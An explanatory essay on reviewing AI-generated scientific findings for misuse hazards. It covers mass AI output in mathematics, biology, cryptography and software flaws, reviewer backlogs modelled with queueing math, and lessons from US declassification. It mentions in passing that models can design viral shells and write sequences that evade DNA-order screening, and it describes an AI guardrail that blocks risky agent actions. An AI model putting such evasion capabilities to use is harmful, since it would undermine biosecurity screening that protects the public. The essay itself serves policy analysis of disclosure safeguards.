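# Reviewing the findings of a scientific AI for hazards when there are thousands of them

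## What is hazard review, and why would a scientific AI strain it?

Hazard review means examining research results before publication to see whether they could help someone cause mass harm. Most could not, but a few could, such as a mutation that lets a virus spread more easily, a working attack on hospital software, or a method for breaking a cipher that banks rely on. Governments, journals and security researchers have long done versions of this work by hand, with cases arriving slowly enough to debate one at a time. A scientific AI, meaning an AI system that people use to answer scientific questions or produce results, could produce several hundred cases a day for review.

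Reviewers assess findings. A finding is one result that its holder could release by itself, such as a proof, a mechanism, a design or a software flaw. It is hazardous if its release would materially help someone cause serious harm. Slight help doesn't count, because almost any fact about chemistry helps a poisoner a little. Disclosure review is the decision whether to release a finding, withhold it, or release it only in part or to selected people. For instance, a security researcher who discovers a flaw in a web browser will usually tell the browser's maker first and publish the details once a fix exists.

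The decision can go wrong in two ways. Over-withholding means keeping back a finding that was safe to release. For example, a reviewer might block a better method of growing flu vaccine because the paper explains how the virus grows, and the vaccine then arrives late or never. Under-withholding means releasing a finding that should have been withheld. A reviewer might mistake a report of a flaw in hospital software for a routine bug report, and criminals then exploit the flaw before the hospitals can fix it. Reviewers told never to make one of these errors will make more of the other. Over-withholding is also harder to notice, because the patients who would have had the vaccine sooner will probably never hear that it was possible, whereas an attack on a hospital has victims and investigators.

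### The Scientist AI proposal

One well-known plan for a scientific AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) argued that the main danger in advanced AI comes from agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. They proposed instead building a Scientist AI, which would predict and explain but pursue no goals of its own.

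The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Answers come as probabilities. In outline, the machine asks what each theory implies and weights the reply by how credible the data make that theory:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories under consideration. If two theories fit the data equally well but disagree about whether a drug will work, the machine should report the uncertainty rather than choose one theory. Bengio and colleagues wanted such a system to speed up human research and to serve as a guardrail on AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the estimate passed a threshold. In June 2025 Bengio launched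 LawZero, a nonprofit, to build the system, whose intended uses include speeding up scientific discovery.

Even if the plan works perfectly, and the AI has no goals, deceives nobody and is right about how sure to be, its custodian (the organisation that runs it and holds its answers) still has to decide which answers to publish. An AI without goals won't act on a dangerous finding, but a person who reads it could. For example, a correct account of what makes a pathogen more transmissible is just as useful to a malicious reader whether or not the system that produced it has goals.

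*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes experts who prefer systems built for one research purpose, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, over agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. These experts see autonomy as the source of uncertainty. But several of the worrying capabilities in the same article need no autonomy, since a model can exercise them just by answering a question. Current models can design new outer shells for viruses, forecast how pathogens will evolve, and write genetic sequences that evade the screening software meant to catch dangerous orders.

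Publishing is an action, so a custodian could use the guardrail to estimate how likely a given publication is to cause harm. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold for acceptable risk. The estimate would also depend on who reads the finding and what they want, and intent is hard to judge even for a company that can watch its users. Bettelheim and Owens reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had disrupted five possible attempts to use its systems in ways that could support biological weapons, and that the company wanted account and institutional signals to establish which users were legitimate. The publisher of a paper has no such signals, because anyone can read it without the publisher learning who they are.

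### Hundreds of findings at once

All this is harder to manage when findings arrive hundreds at a time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The model had solved or advanced 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That was roughly one in eleven of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

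According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved about 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, cost between $100 and $1,000. The pace was also new. In August the company had published only ten results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and people had worked with the model to turn those into manuscripts.

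OpenAI's announcement of the 722 papers, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covers revisions, citations, the quality of the writing and computer-checked proofs. It describes no check for misuse before the papers were posted, and no public account of one has come to light. The closest passage is about OpenAI's efforts to release the model responsibly, not about the papers. The mathematicians who objected to the release were concerned about access and understanding, not hazards. An independent advisory group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI followed some of this advice but did not agree to stop the testing.

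For most of these papers, the lack of a hazard check probably did no harm. One of the most celebrated is a theorem about the Riemann zeta function and the spacing of the prime numbers, and Leech and colleagues rated its practical use as "none". But reviewers can't exempt all of mathematics. The ten August results included one in lattice cryptography, the study of ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. A theorem in that field can weaken a cipher or support its security, so somebody has to look at the paper to know which it does.

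An example from biology is closer to the usual fears. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a new enzyme system. Claude agents had searched large DNA databases with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, 2026). According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. A single announcement can therefore draw on thousands of candidates, any of which the company could in principle publish separately.

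There is also no known account of a hazard review before this announcement. The discovery caused controversy, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

It is also unclear what a reviewer could have done with the case, because nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did. Anthropic pointed out that CRISPR, now the foundation of gene-editing medicine, was first noticed as an odd repeated sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. A hazard reviewer would have had almost no basis for judging that observation. People discover the uses of some findings, good and bad, years after release, and a reviewer can weigh only what is understood at the time of publication.

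A company can restrict access to a model without reviewing what the model has produced. Anthropic's published precautions against misuse in biology apply to the model. In an August 2026 trial, Claude designed 1,320 small proteins meant to bind to chosen targets, and 354 of them did so in laboratory tests. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) calls such capabilities dual-use, meaning they can serve both medicine and weapons, and states that protein design remained unavailable for general access in the Claude Fable 5 model. The company nonetheless shared the prompts and all the laboratory and computer data from the trial, and described no separate review of the designs. That may well have been right, since a protein of this kind is an early step towards a drug.

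### What volume multiplies

The most obvious effect of volume is that reviewers have more decisions to make. The number of results rose from ten in August to 372 in October, a 37-fold increase. If each result takes the same time to review, the work grows by the same factor, and the results reviewers can't get to form a backlog.

Reviewers' hours are not interchangeable, though, because each finding needs somebody who understands it. The October papers ranged from number theory and topology to mathematical physics. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, more than three dozen mathematicians used words such as "overwhelming" and "unprecedented" for the release. The Verge's headline was that the field would need years to make sense of it. One 62-page paper settles whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution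 in fractions. Few people can read such a proof closely, and a hazard reviewer would also need some knowledge of what attackers want and what they already have.

Without the right expertise, reviewers judge findings by superficial signs. One target in Anthropic's protein trial was a surface protein of Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. A generalist might withhold the designs because of the virus's name alone, but a virologist would see that a molecule built to bind to the outside of the virus could be the beginning of a treatment. A generalist could just as easily release a dangerous result because it has a dull title.

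The number of possible combinations grows even faster. Ten findings form 45 pairs, while 372 form 69,006 pairs and about 8.5 million sets of three. Between August and October, the number of findings rose 37-fold and the number of pairs rose more than 1,500-fold. Almost all of these pairs are meaningless and not worth reviewing, but harmless findings can sometimes add up to a hazardous one, and a procedure that judges each finding alone cannot catch that.

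The October papers already depend on one another. The proof about solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and four papers cite the theorem on the zeta function, as Leech and colleagues noted. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of one sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. A reviewer who judged each of the three separately would have missed the connection.

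### Checking for truth and checking for safety

Mathematicians had a partial solution to the large number of results, though it may not work for hazard review. About 42% of the October results came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that every step follows from the steps before it. This check takes little human attention, however long the proof is.

But Lean only checks the proof of the statement someone typed in. A person has to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem, and Leech and colleagues pointed out that, as of 10 October, nobody had done this for the whole release. Safety is harder to check than truth because there is no agreed formal statement of it to type in. Whether a finding is safe to release depends on who might use it, what else they know, what equipment they own and how good the defences are, so the answer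 for the same theorem can change from one year to the next.

The two checks can conflict, because a confirmed result is more useful to everybody, including someone who means harm. Anthropic's protein data are an example, though the material is very likely harmless. Laboratory tests narrowed the 1,320 candidates available to a reader down to 354 that worked, and added measurements. Had the designs been for toxins, the testing would have saved an attacker weeks of effort.

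Hazard review also has to happen before publication, whereas anyone can test a mathematical claim afterwards, and the more people try, the better. OpenAI posted its papers, found the sign error and withdrew three of them within a day, and it had repaired 14 others by the time Leech and colleagues wrote. Such repairs are ordinary in research mathematics. Constantin noted that every earlier version of the papers will stay public, which is good practice for checking correctness because readers can see what changed. Keeping every version of a hazardous finding public would be dangerous, and even deleting them would not remove the copies that readers had already saved.

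Hazard review therefore has to happen before publication, and it cannot be crowdsourced, because showing a suspect finding to a thousand volunteers amounts to releasing it. A small number of people whom the custodian trusts must do the work while the rest of the field waits. In biology, they may have to begin before anyone knows whether the finding is true, because laboratory tests of a protein design take weeks and the computer can propose the next batch in a day or two.

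## How many findings could human experts review?

A backlog of unreviewed findings forms when findings arrive faster than reviewers can judge them. Its size depends on the arrival rate, which is the number of findings that come in each week, and the capacity, which is the number reviewers can judge in a week.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a scientific AI produces 1,000 findings a week and its custodian employs 20 experts, each of whom can judge five a week. That allows one working day per finding, which is brisk for unfamiliar science. The experts can decide 100 findings a week between them, so the backlog grows by 900. In general:

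backlog after t weeks = starting backlog + (arrival rate − capacity) × t

After a year the backlog is 46,800 findings. If the AI then stopped producing new ones, the experts would need 468 weeks, or nine years, to clear it. If most of the findings are harmless, the custodian is withholding tens of thousands of harmless results that nobody decided to withhold.

### Why waits lengthen before the queue overflows

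In practice, 200 experts would fall behind, even though they would be enough by the formula (200 × 5 = 1,000). Findings arrive unevenly, and some take much longer to judge than others. In a quiet week some reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the idle hours for a busy week.

The simplest model in queueing theory shows how much this matters. It has one reviewer, findings that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around their average. The average time from a finding's arrival to the decision is then:

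average time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

For one expert who can judge five findings a week, the formula gives these times:

| Findings arriving per week | Share of the expert's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 2 working days |
| 4 | 80% | 1 week |
| 4.5 | 90% | 2 weeks |
| 4.9 | 98% | 10 weeks |

Increasing the number of findings from 4 a week to 4.9 adds less than a quarter to the work but makes the average wait ten times longer. At 5 a week, the wait has no stable average and the backlog tends to grow without limit. A custodian who wants quick decisions therefore has to pay for experts who are idle part of the time.

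Sharing one queue among many reviewers shortens waits a great deal if any of them can take any case. Suppose 90 findings a week go to the 20 experts. If every expert can judge every finding, the same assumptions give an average wait of about two working hours before somebody picks a finding up. If each expert covers a separate speciality and receives 4.5 findings a week, which is closer to how hazard review of science works, the average wait is about nine working days. The staff and workload are the same in both cases, but in the second an idle topologist can't help a virologist with a backlog.

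Large batches add to the backlog. OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would have kept the 20 experts busy for just over seven weeks, even if nothing else had arrived and every expert could review any of the papers.

### Two weeks for four papers

One working day per finding was an assumption, and a case from November 2026 suggests that a difficult finding takes longer. On 16 November, Anthropic privately shared results by an internal version of Claude with several outside cryptographers. The results concerned lattice cryptography, which web browsers and messaging apps already use.

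The cryptographers belonged to a new volunteer panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 listed members, mostly university researchers, serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break in a cipher. The group launched amid online speculation about AI breakthroughs against encryption (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

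Anthropic published the results in four papers on 30 November, and the panel gave its verdict the same day. According to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper described a new quantum attack and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The attack applies to the kind of lattice used in two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

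Judging how dangerous this attack was required experts. A lattice of this kind is built from k blocks of size n. A cipher is supposed to become infeasible to break as it gets bigger, but if k stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. The two standards, however, keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k, and the number of operations the attack needs climbs steeply with k. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts that number far above 2^1000 quantum operations for even the smallest versions, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. A reviewer who knew only that the paper described a faster attack on a US standard might well have withheld it.

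The panel also expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, but could not tell whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended that organisations continue moving to the new ciphers, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. It therefore judged this version of the finding safe to discuss, but warned that the next version might not be.

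Other experts needed more time or reached narrower conclusions. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits advised users of the standards to do nothing for now. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) wrote that it would take "weeks or months" to work out what the results meant for the standards themselves. On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026).

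Nobody has published the hours the panel spent, so this estimate is a rough guess. If six members each gave a quarter of their time for ten working days, the review took 15 expert-days, or nearly four expert-days per paper. At that pace, the 20 experts in the invented example could decide on about 27 findings a week instead of 100. The panel also had a lot of help from computers. Anthropic supplied proofs in Lean, so a computer had already confirmed the mathematics, and the panel used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost.

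The AI works faster than this. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, developed and checked an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). At that rate, it could complete five such projects one after another in the panel's two weeks, and a company can run many at once. The HAWK attack was easier to check than the lattice result, since anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret key. Even so, when The Hacker News reviewed the case, there was no public decision on whether HAWK's security claims or its place in the standards process would change.

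Two weeks was also long enough for rumours to spread. Martin described false claims on social media that RSA, one of the most widely used ciphers, had been broken. A custodian who holds back a finding for careful review can expect some rumours, because even a small panel's colleagues will notice that something is going on.

### The findings that stayed secret

The panel could discuss the lattice papers openly once Anthropic had published them, but a second group of findings was much harder to handle. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used every day online. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They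 said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

The public learned from this partial release that the weaknesses existed and that organisations should replace their older ciphers sooner, but not which ciphers had the problem. Even this took months to arrange. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks between the government and the companies to the summer. The official announcement came on 2 December from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the three bodies told the public that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

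Secrecy reduced the number of people who could help. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, while everyone else worked from hints. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) also noted that NIST seemed to have expressed confidence only in the published lattice papers. The head of one large internet company advised people to assume that the two main families of older ciphers had the problem, while a former NSA official thought the public was reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian worried that organisations would take down important systems by rushing to replace their encryption.

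The government also tried to slow the arrival of new findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reported the request, but wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The NSA was considering further rules, including requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography and letting the agency see any significant code-breaking result first.

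A pause is a crude way to limit output. It stops the queue from growing, but it also stops the useful work. One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The case for the pause is that a stolen finding could help an attacker before the defenders have finished, and VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared such theft by China. Whether a pause is justified depends on how well the companies can guard their results, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

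A handful of findings in one branch of mathematics occupied three AI companies, a panel of leading academics and at least four US government bodies for several months.

### Software flaws in bulk

Software security is the closest present-day example of hazardous findings arriving in large numbers. A flaw in a widely used program is hazardous until the people who maintain the program release a fix and users install it.

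In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company had professional reviewers check the most severe ones before it contacted the maintainers, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with unchecked reports. At the time of the announcement, the reviewers had checked 198 reports by hand, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

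Well-staffed maintainers can review many reports. A month earlier, Anthropic had described a two-week project in which Claude examined nearly 6,000 files of code from the Firefox browser. The company sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which had invited bulk submissions. Mozilla confirmed 22 security flaws, rated 14 of them high severity and fixed most of them in the next release. But Mozilla has a paid security team that knows its code, while many important programs depend on a few volunteers.

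One of these is curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports had described real flaws, and that about 20% looked like worthless AI-generated text. Each report typically occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour, sometimes up to three hours. Even if each report took only three people half an hour, the team worked about 30 person-hours for every real flaw. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

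Most of the flaws in the reports to curl did not exist, while most of those that Anthropic's reviewers checked were real. Real and false reports both take up reviewers' limited time. A false report can take longer, because a reviewer who can't reproduce the flaw has to work out whether the report or the test is wrong.

The US National Vulnerability Database shows how hard it can be for a central office to keep up with a growing number of findings. NIST runs this public catalogue of software flaws, and its analysts add details such as how severe a flaw is and which products contain it. The office fell badly behind in early 2024. By March 2025 it had returned to its earlier pace, but submissions had risen 32% during 2024 and the backlog was still growing. NIST processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not keep up. In April 2026 it stopped trying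 to analyse every flaw and began to focus on those that attackers were already using or that affected federal and other critical software.

Delays in disclosure review keep a finding from everybody, whereas delays at the database leave defenders short of information about flaws that are already public and that attackers can read about. In both cases, the staff worked faster than ever, or could have, but the growth in new items to review cancelled the gain.

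Software flaws are also easier to handle. A reviewer can often find out whether a flaw is real by running the program, and the maintainer can usually remove the hazard with a patch. No patch can remove the hazard of a method for making a virus more transmissible, so a reviewer who withholds such a finding may have to keep withholding it for decades and reconsider the decision whenever the surrounding science changes.

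### Prepublication review of former officials

Governments have longer experience of checking manuscripts before release. Former US intelligence and defence officials who had access to secrets must generally submit their writings for approval before publishing. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has a board for this, and the Pentagon has its own review office. Their reviewers are there to remove classified information, so they can rely on existing rules about what is secret, which hazard reviewers lack.

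Courts accepted prepublication review on the understanding that it would be quick. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the CIA's right to review a former officer's writing but held that the agency should answer within 30 days. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without submitting it for review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. An author who finds the review too slow therefore takes a serious risk by publishing without it.

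Long manuscripts often take far more than 30 days to review. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator, waited more than seven months for the Pentagon to clear his book about the abuse of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and the reviewers required 113 deletions. Mark Esper, a former defence secretary, submitted a memoir to the Pentagon in May 2021 and sued that November over deletions on about 60 pages. He dropped the case early in 2022, after the Pentagon allowed most of the disputed text. The reversal suggests that much of the text had been safe to publish all along, though a lawsuit by a former cabinet member also puts unusual pressure on reviewers.

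More time did not guarantee agreement either, even on a single manuscript. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, submitted a book to the White House's National Security Council at the end of December 2019. A career official worked through it with him for about four months and concluded that the revised text contained no classified information. A second official then reviewed it and decided that it did. The government sued in June 2020 to stop the book. The judge refused because the publisher had already shipped copies across the country, but thought that Bolton had probably exposed secrets.

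Five former officials challenged the whole system in 2019, in the case that became *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the agencies' standards were too vague and that the lack of firm deadlines silenced people who had something to contribute to public debate. A district court dismissed the case in 2020, an appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022. This left the agencies with little outside pressure to decide faster. Individual reviewers have little reason to hurry, because they could lose their careers for releasing a secret but probably not for delaying a memoir.

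Many AI findings would be quicker to review than a memoir, which has hundreds of pages and may concern several agencies. But a new discovery is harder to review in one respect, because no guide lists its dangers, whereas a memoir's reviewers look for information that somebody has already marked as secret.

### Could custodians hire more reviewers?

A company rich enough to run a scientific AI can pay for more reviewers, so money alone is not the obstacle, at least at 1,000 findings a week. At the pace in the invented example, reviewing that many would take 200 experts to keep up and perhaps 220 to keep the waits short. If each expert cost $300,000 a year, 220 would cost $66 million, which is small compared with what the leading AI companies spend on computing.

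Finding the people is much harder. Even in cryptography, a large and well-organised field, the panel that judged four papers included some of the best-known specialists in the world. A custodian would need a comparable group for virology, toxicology, control systems and every other subject the AI works in. These people already have jobs, and many of them are making the discoveries or building the defences that the review is supposed to protect. Training new experts takes years, whereas OpenAI's published results grew 37-fold in two months.

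Growth in the number of findings also limits how long a round of hiring can help. If the number doubles every six months, a custodian who doubles the staff can keep up for six more months, and doubling it again means hiring twice as many people as the first time.

Secrecy rules would further reduce the number of experts available to review findings. At least five of the 21 panel members list only employers outside the United States. One of Reuters' sources warned that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. AI companies also employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions if the NSA's proposed clearance rules took effect.

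The best counterexample is the NSA. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, and VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and deal with an encryption emergency. A state can evidently gather a great deal of expertise in one field if it spends decades doing so. But one agency would then be the bottleneck for every serious finding in cryptography, and few other sciences have an equivalent. The NSA also has interests of its own, since it breaks codes and may have a use for a weakness that threatens the public's encryption.

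Better tools could let the experts review more in the same time, as they did for the lattice panel. If all 21 members gave one day a week, and each finding took the nearly four expert-days guessed at above, they could complete five or six reviews a week. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would then take them about two and a half years. Most of those papers plainly don't deserve four days of review, and a competent mathematician could dismiss many of them in minutes. But a person or a tool would still have to pick out the few that deserve it before an expert has read them.

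## What happened when the US government reviewed its secrets page by page?

In 1995, President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12958 gave US government agencies five years to decide which records more than 25 years old should stay secret. From 2000, the rest would be declassified automatically, meaning that their secrecy markings would be removed so that the public could read them. A decision to keep an old record secret when the rules would otherwise release it is called an exemption.

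The agencies' reviewers, like the officials who check memoirs, worked from existing markings and written guides, and much of the material was out of date after 25 years. They still fell far behind. Outsiders later tallied the pages, the costs and some of the mistakes, so this is one of the few kinds of disclosure review with measured results.

The early figures come from the Moynihan Commission, a twelve-member body that Congress set up under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) lists John Deutch, who had just stepped down as head of the CIA, among the members. The commissioners accepted that some information will always need protection.

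### A billion and a half pages

*Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, estimates that more than 1.5 billion pages at least 25 years old were still secret.

| Holder | Old secret pages (millions) | Pages it planned to review (millions) | Pages declassified by January 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 500 | no figure | 33.1 million |
| Army | 270 | 270 | 0 |
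| Energy Department | 230 | 132 | 1.6 million |
| Air Force | 176 | 176 | 7.5 million |
| CIA | 166 | 59 | 19,600 |
| National Security Agency | 129 | 53 | 1.9 million |
| State Department | 45 | no figure | 12.5 million |
| Four smaller holders | 62 | 27 | about 0.6 million |
| Total | 1,579 | 719 | 57.2 million |

The agencies planned to review about 719 million pages, less than half of the total. The commission concluded that they were exempting the rest, over three quarters of a billion pages. That figure is probably too high, because it includes all 566 million pages held by the Navy, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which didn't say how many they planned to review. The agencies that did give figures were exempting about 295 million.

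A little over a year after the order took effect, agencies had declassified about 57 million pages, but progress was worse than this total suggests. Four fifths of the pages came from the Navy and the State Department, and the agencies with stated plans had declassified less than 2% of what they intended to review. The CIA had declassified 19,600 pages, enough to fill about seven boxes.

Staff estimated the page totals from the number of boxes that seemed to hold secrets, since nobody had read the pages to count them. Some of those boxes also held unclassified papers, duplicates, shoes, drug samples or, in one case, a mock hand grenade. The commission therefore warned that there might be less to review than estimated. The custodian of a scientific AI would know exactly how many findings it held.

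### Why agencies kept reading every line

Clinton wanted to declassify records on a large scale without needing enough people to read every line. Most agencies told the commission that they would read every line anyway, partly because the descriptions on files were vague and sometimes wrong about the contents or the level of secrecy. A reviewer who relied on those descriptions might release something dangerous.

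Habit mattered too, because most agencies had only ever declassified records line by line, usually to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anybody ask for federal records. That method suits a historian who wants one file but is a poor way to get through 270 million pages. The staff had no training in any other.

The deadline also had little force at first. Some agencies submitted their plans late or with few details, and the White House's National Security Council, which had helped write the order, then paid little attention to whether anyone followed it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) won a waiver by promising a fast review of its older records, but had released none of them under that agreement by the time of the report. Some agencies had done almost nothing after a year. The Commerce Department had finished nearly all of its share, though it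 had few secrets to review.

Earlier rules had made the backlog larger than necessary. Most presidents since Dwight Eisenhower had required officials to write on each secret document a date or event after which it could be declassified. In 1982 Ronald Reagan's order let officials instead write "Originating Agency's Determination Required", which set no date. This soon became the default, and in 1992 officials put it on 95% of the documents they classified. A State Department official called the marking a potential "time bomb", because the agency that wrote each document would one day have to review it, however trivial.

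Officials said they would need a crystal ball to know when a secret would expire. The commission thought this was often an excuse. People who handle military plans, for example, know that a plan may need strict secrecy before an operation and almost none afterwards. But expiry dates had not worked well in the past, since agencies rarely enforced them and a new president's order could cancel them.

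Anyone who withholds AI findings will face the same choice. They could mark a software flaw with the date by which the maintainer expects to fix it, but if they mark everything "until further notice", they will eventually have to review it all again.

### Referrals

Many records contain information from more than one agency. An agency that finds another's information in its files must refer the record to that agency for a decision. At the State Department, referrals to and from other agencies made up as much as a third of the declassification workload. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that 90% of what it produced would need a referral.

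Each referral was slow even before anybody read the record. Staff copied the record, packed it under security rules and sent it by registered mail or handed it to a courier with the right clearance. They did this again for every other agency with an interest, and again if a record came back only partly cleared. The receiving agency had no deadline. If the agency no longer existed, often nobody was willing or able to decide, and the record stayed secret.

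Referrals can also keep more records secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that three agencies must all approve a record before its release, and that each takes a year and approves 80% of the records it sees. If their decisions are independent, only about 51% of the records are released (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though no agency is especially cautious. If the agencies review the records one after another, release takes three years.

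A scientific AI's findings could run into the same trouble. For example, a method for designing viral proteins might need review by a virologist, a specialist in the software that screens DNA orders, and a government office, and each would have objections the others could not judge.

### What a page costs to review

Some agencies estimated that line-by-line review cost a dollar or more per page. The commission listed this alongside three lower figures from the National Archives, which holds the government's permanent records. The last column shows what 1.5 billion pages would cost at each rate.

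| Method | Cost per page | Cost of 1.5 billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| Line by line | $1 or more | $1.5 billion or more |
| Sampling of records, 1992 | about 7 cents | about $105 million |
| All National Archives declassification, 1995 | about 1.8 cents | about $27 million |
| Bulk release, 1994 | under 0.04 cents | under $600,000 |

The 1995 rate comes from dividing that year's $2 million budget by the 111 million pages the Archives reviewed and released. The bulk figure comes from a separate 1994 order in which Clinton declassified about 40 million pages, mostly from the Second World War onwards and some as recent as the Vietnam War. At less than $400 per million pages, the release cost under $16,000, or about a dollar per box. This figure is so low that it probably leaves out much of the time agencies spent deciding what to hold back.

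Before a bulk release, archivists surveyed whole groups of files, looking at their age, their subject and how well they were indexed. They and the agencies then removed the groups that held highly sensitive material and released the rest unread.

The commission found no sign that this had revealed anything still worth protecting. But less than three years had passed, and systematic searches for mistakes in the open files began only in 1999. The Air Force later withdrew some of the documents from public view. Government auditors judged that this broke the rules on reclassifying released records, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the release had done harm.

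Bulk release worked because most of these secrets had become less harmful with age and the dangerous ones were mostly in known places. A 1950 assessment of a foreign government is unlikely to hurt anyone in 1994, and releasing a few sensitive pages by mistake would probably cause only embarrassment. New scientific findings have not had time to become less harmful.

A more serious difference is that the commission recommended quick, cheap methods only for less sensitive material, such as policy papers and historical records. It listed the kinds of information that would always need zealous protection, and one was anything that would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which is close to the definition of a hazardous finding. The commission's success with bulk release is therefore weak evidence about how to treat a dangerous result in virology.

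Even so, most of a scientific AI's output may be more like the historical records. A custodian knows what question each finding answers, which is more informative than the label on a box of shoes. If hundreds of papers concern the spacing of prime numbers, an expert could plausibly clear them as a group. This could miss a dangerous result in a group that everybody thinks is safe, and lattice cryptography shows that mathematics can contain such results.

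### Why too much stayed secret

Overclassification means keeping information secret unnecessarily or for too long. The commission explained it mostly by what officials stood to gain or lose. Making a record secret and leaving it that way was easier than releasing it. Agencies had few incentives to declassify and answered to almost nobody if they didn't.

Many of the people in charge had trained only in security, so their job had always been to keep information secret. At one Energy Department laboratory, many applicants for the post of classification officer were security guards seeking promotion. An employee at another agency said some officials saw members of the public who asked for records as "the enemy" and felt that helping them was not part of their job. At a meeting on carrying out the 1995 order, officials spent much of the time discussing ways to avoid it.

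Of the six presidential orders that the commission compared, only Jimmy Carter's had officials weigh the public's right to know against the need for protection. Agencies also had a broad legal duty to protect intelligence "sources and methods", and the commission thought they often cited it by rote, without considering what harm a release would do.

A shortage of money was part of the problem, but some agencies did well without extra funds. The Air Force, for example, won a government award for a declassification programme that it staffed with reservists and equipped with computers other offices had thrown out.

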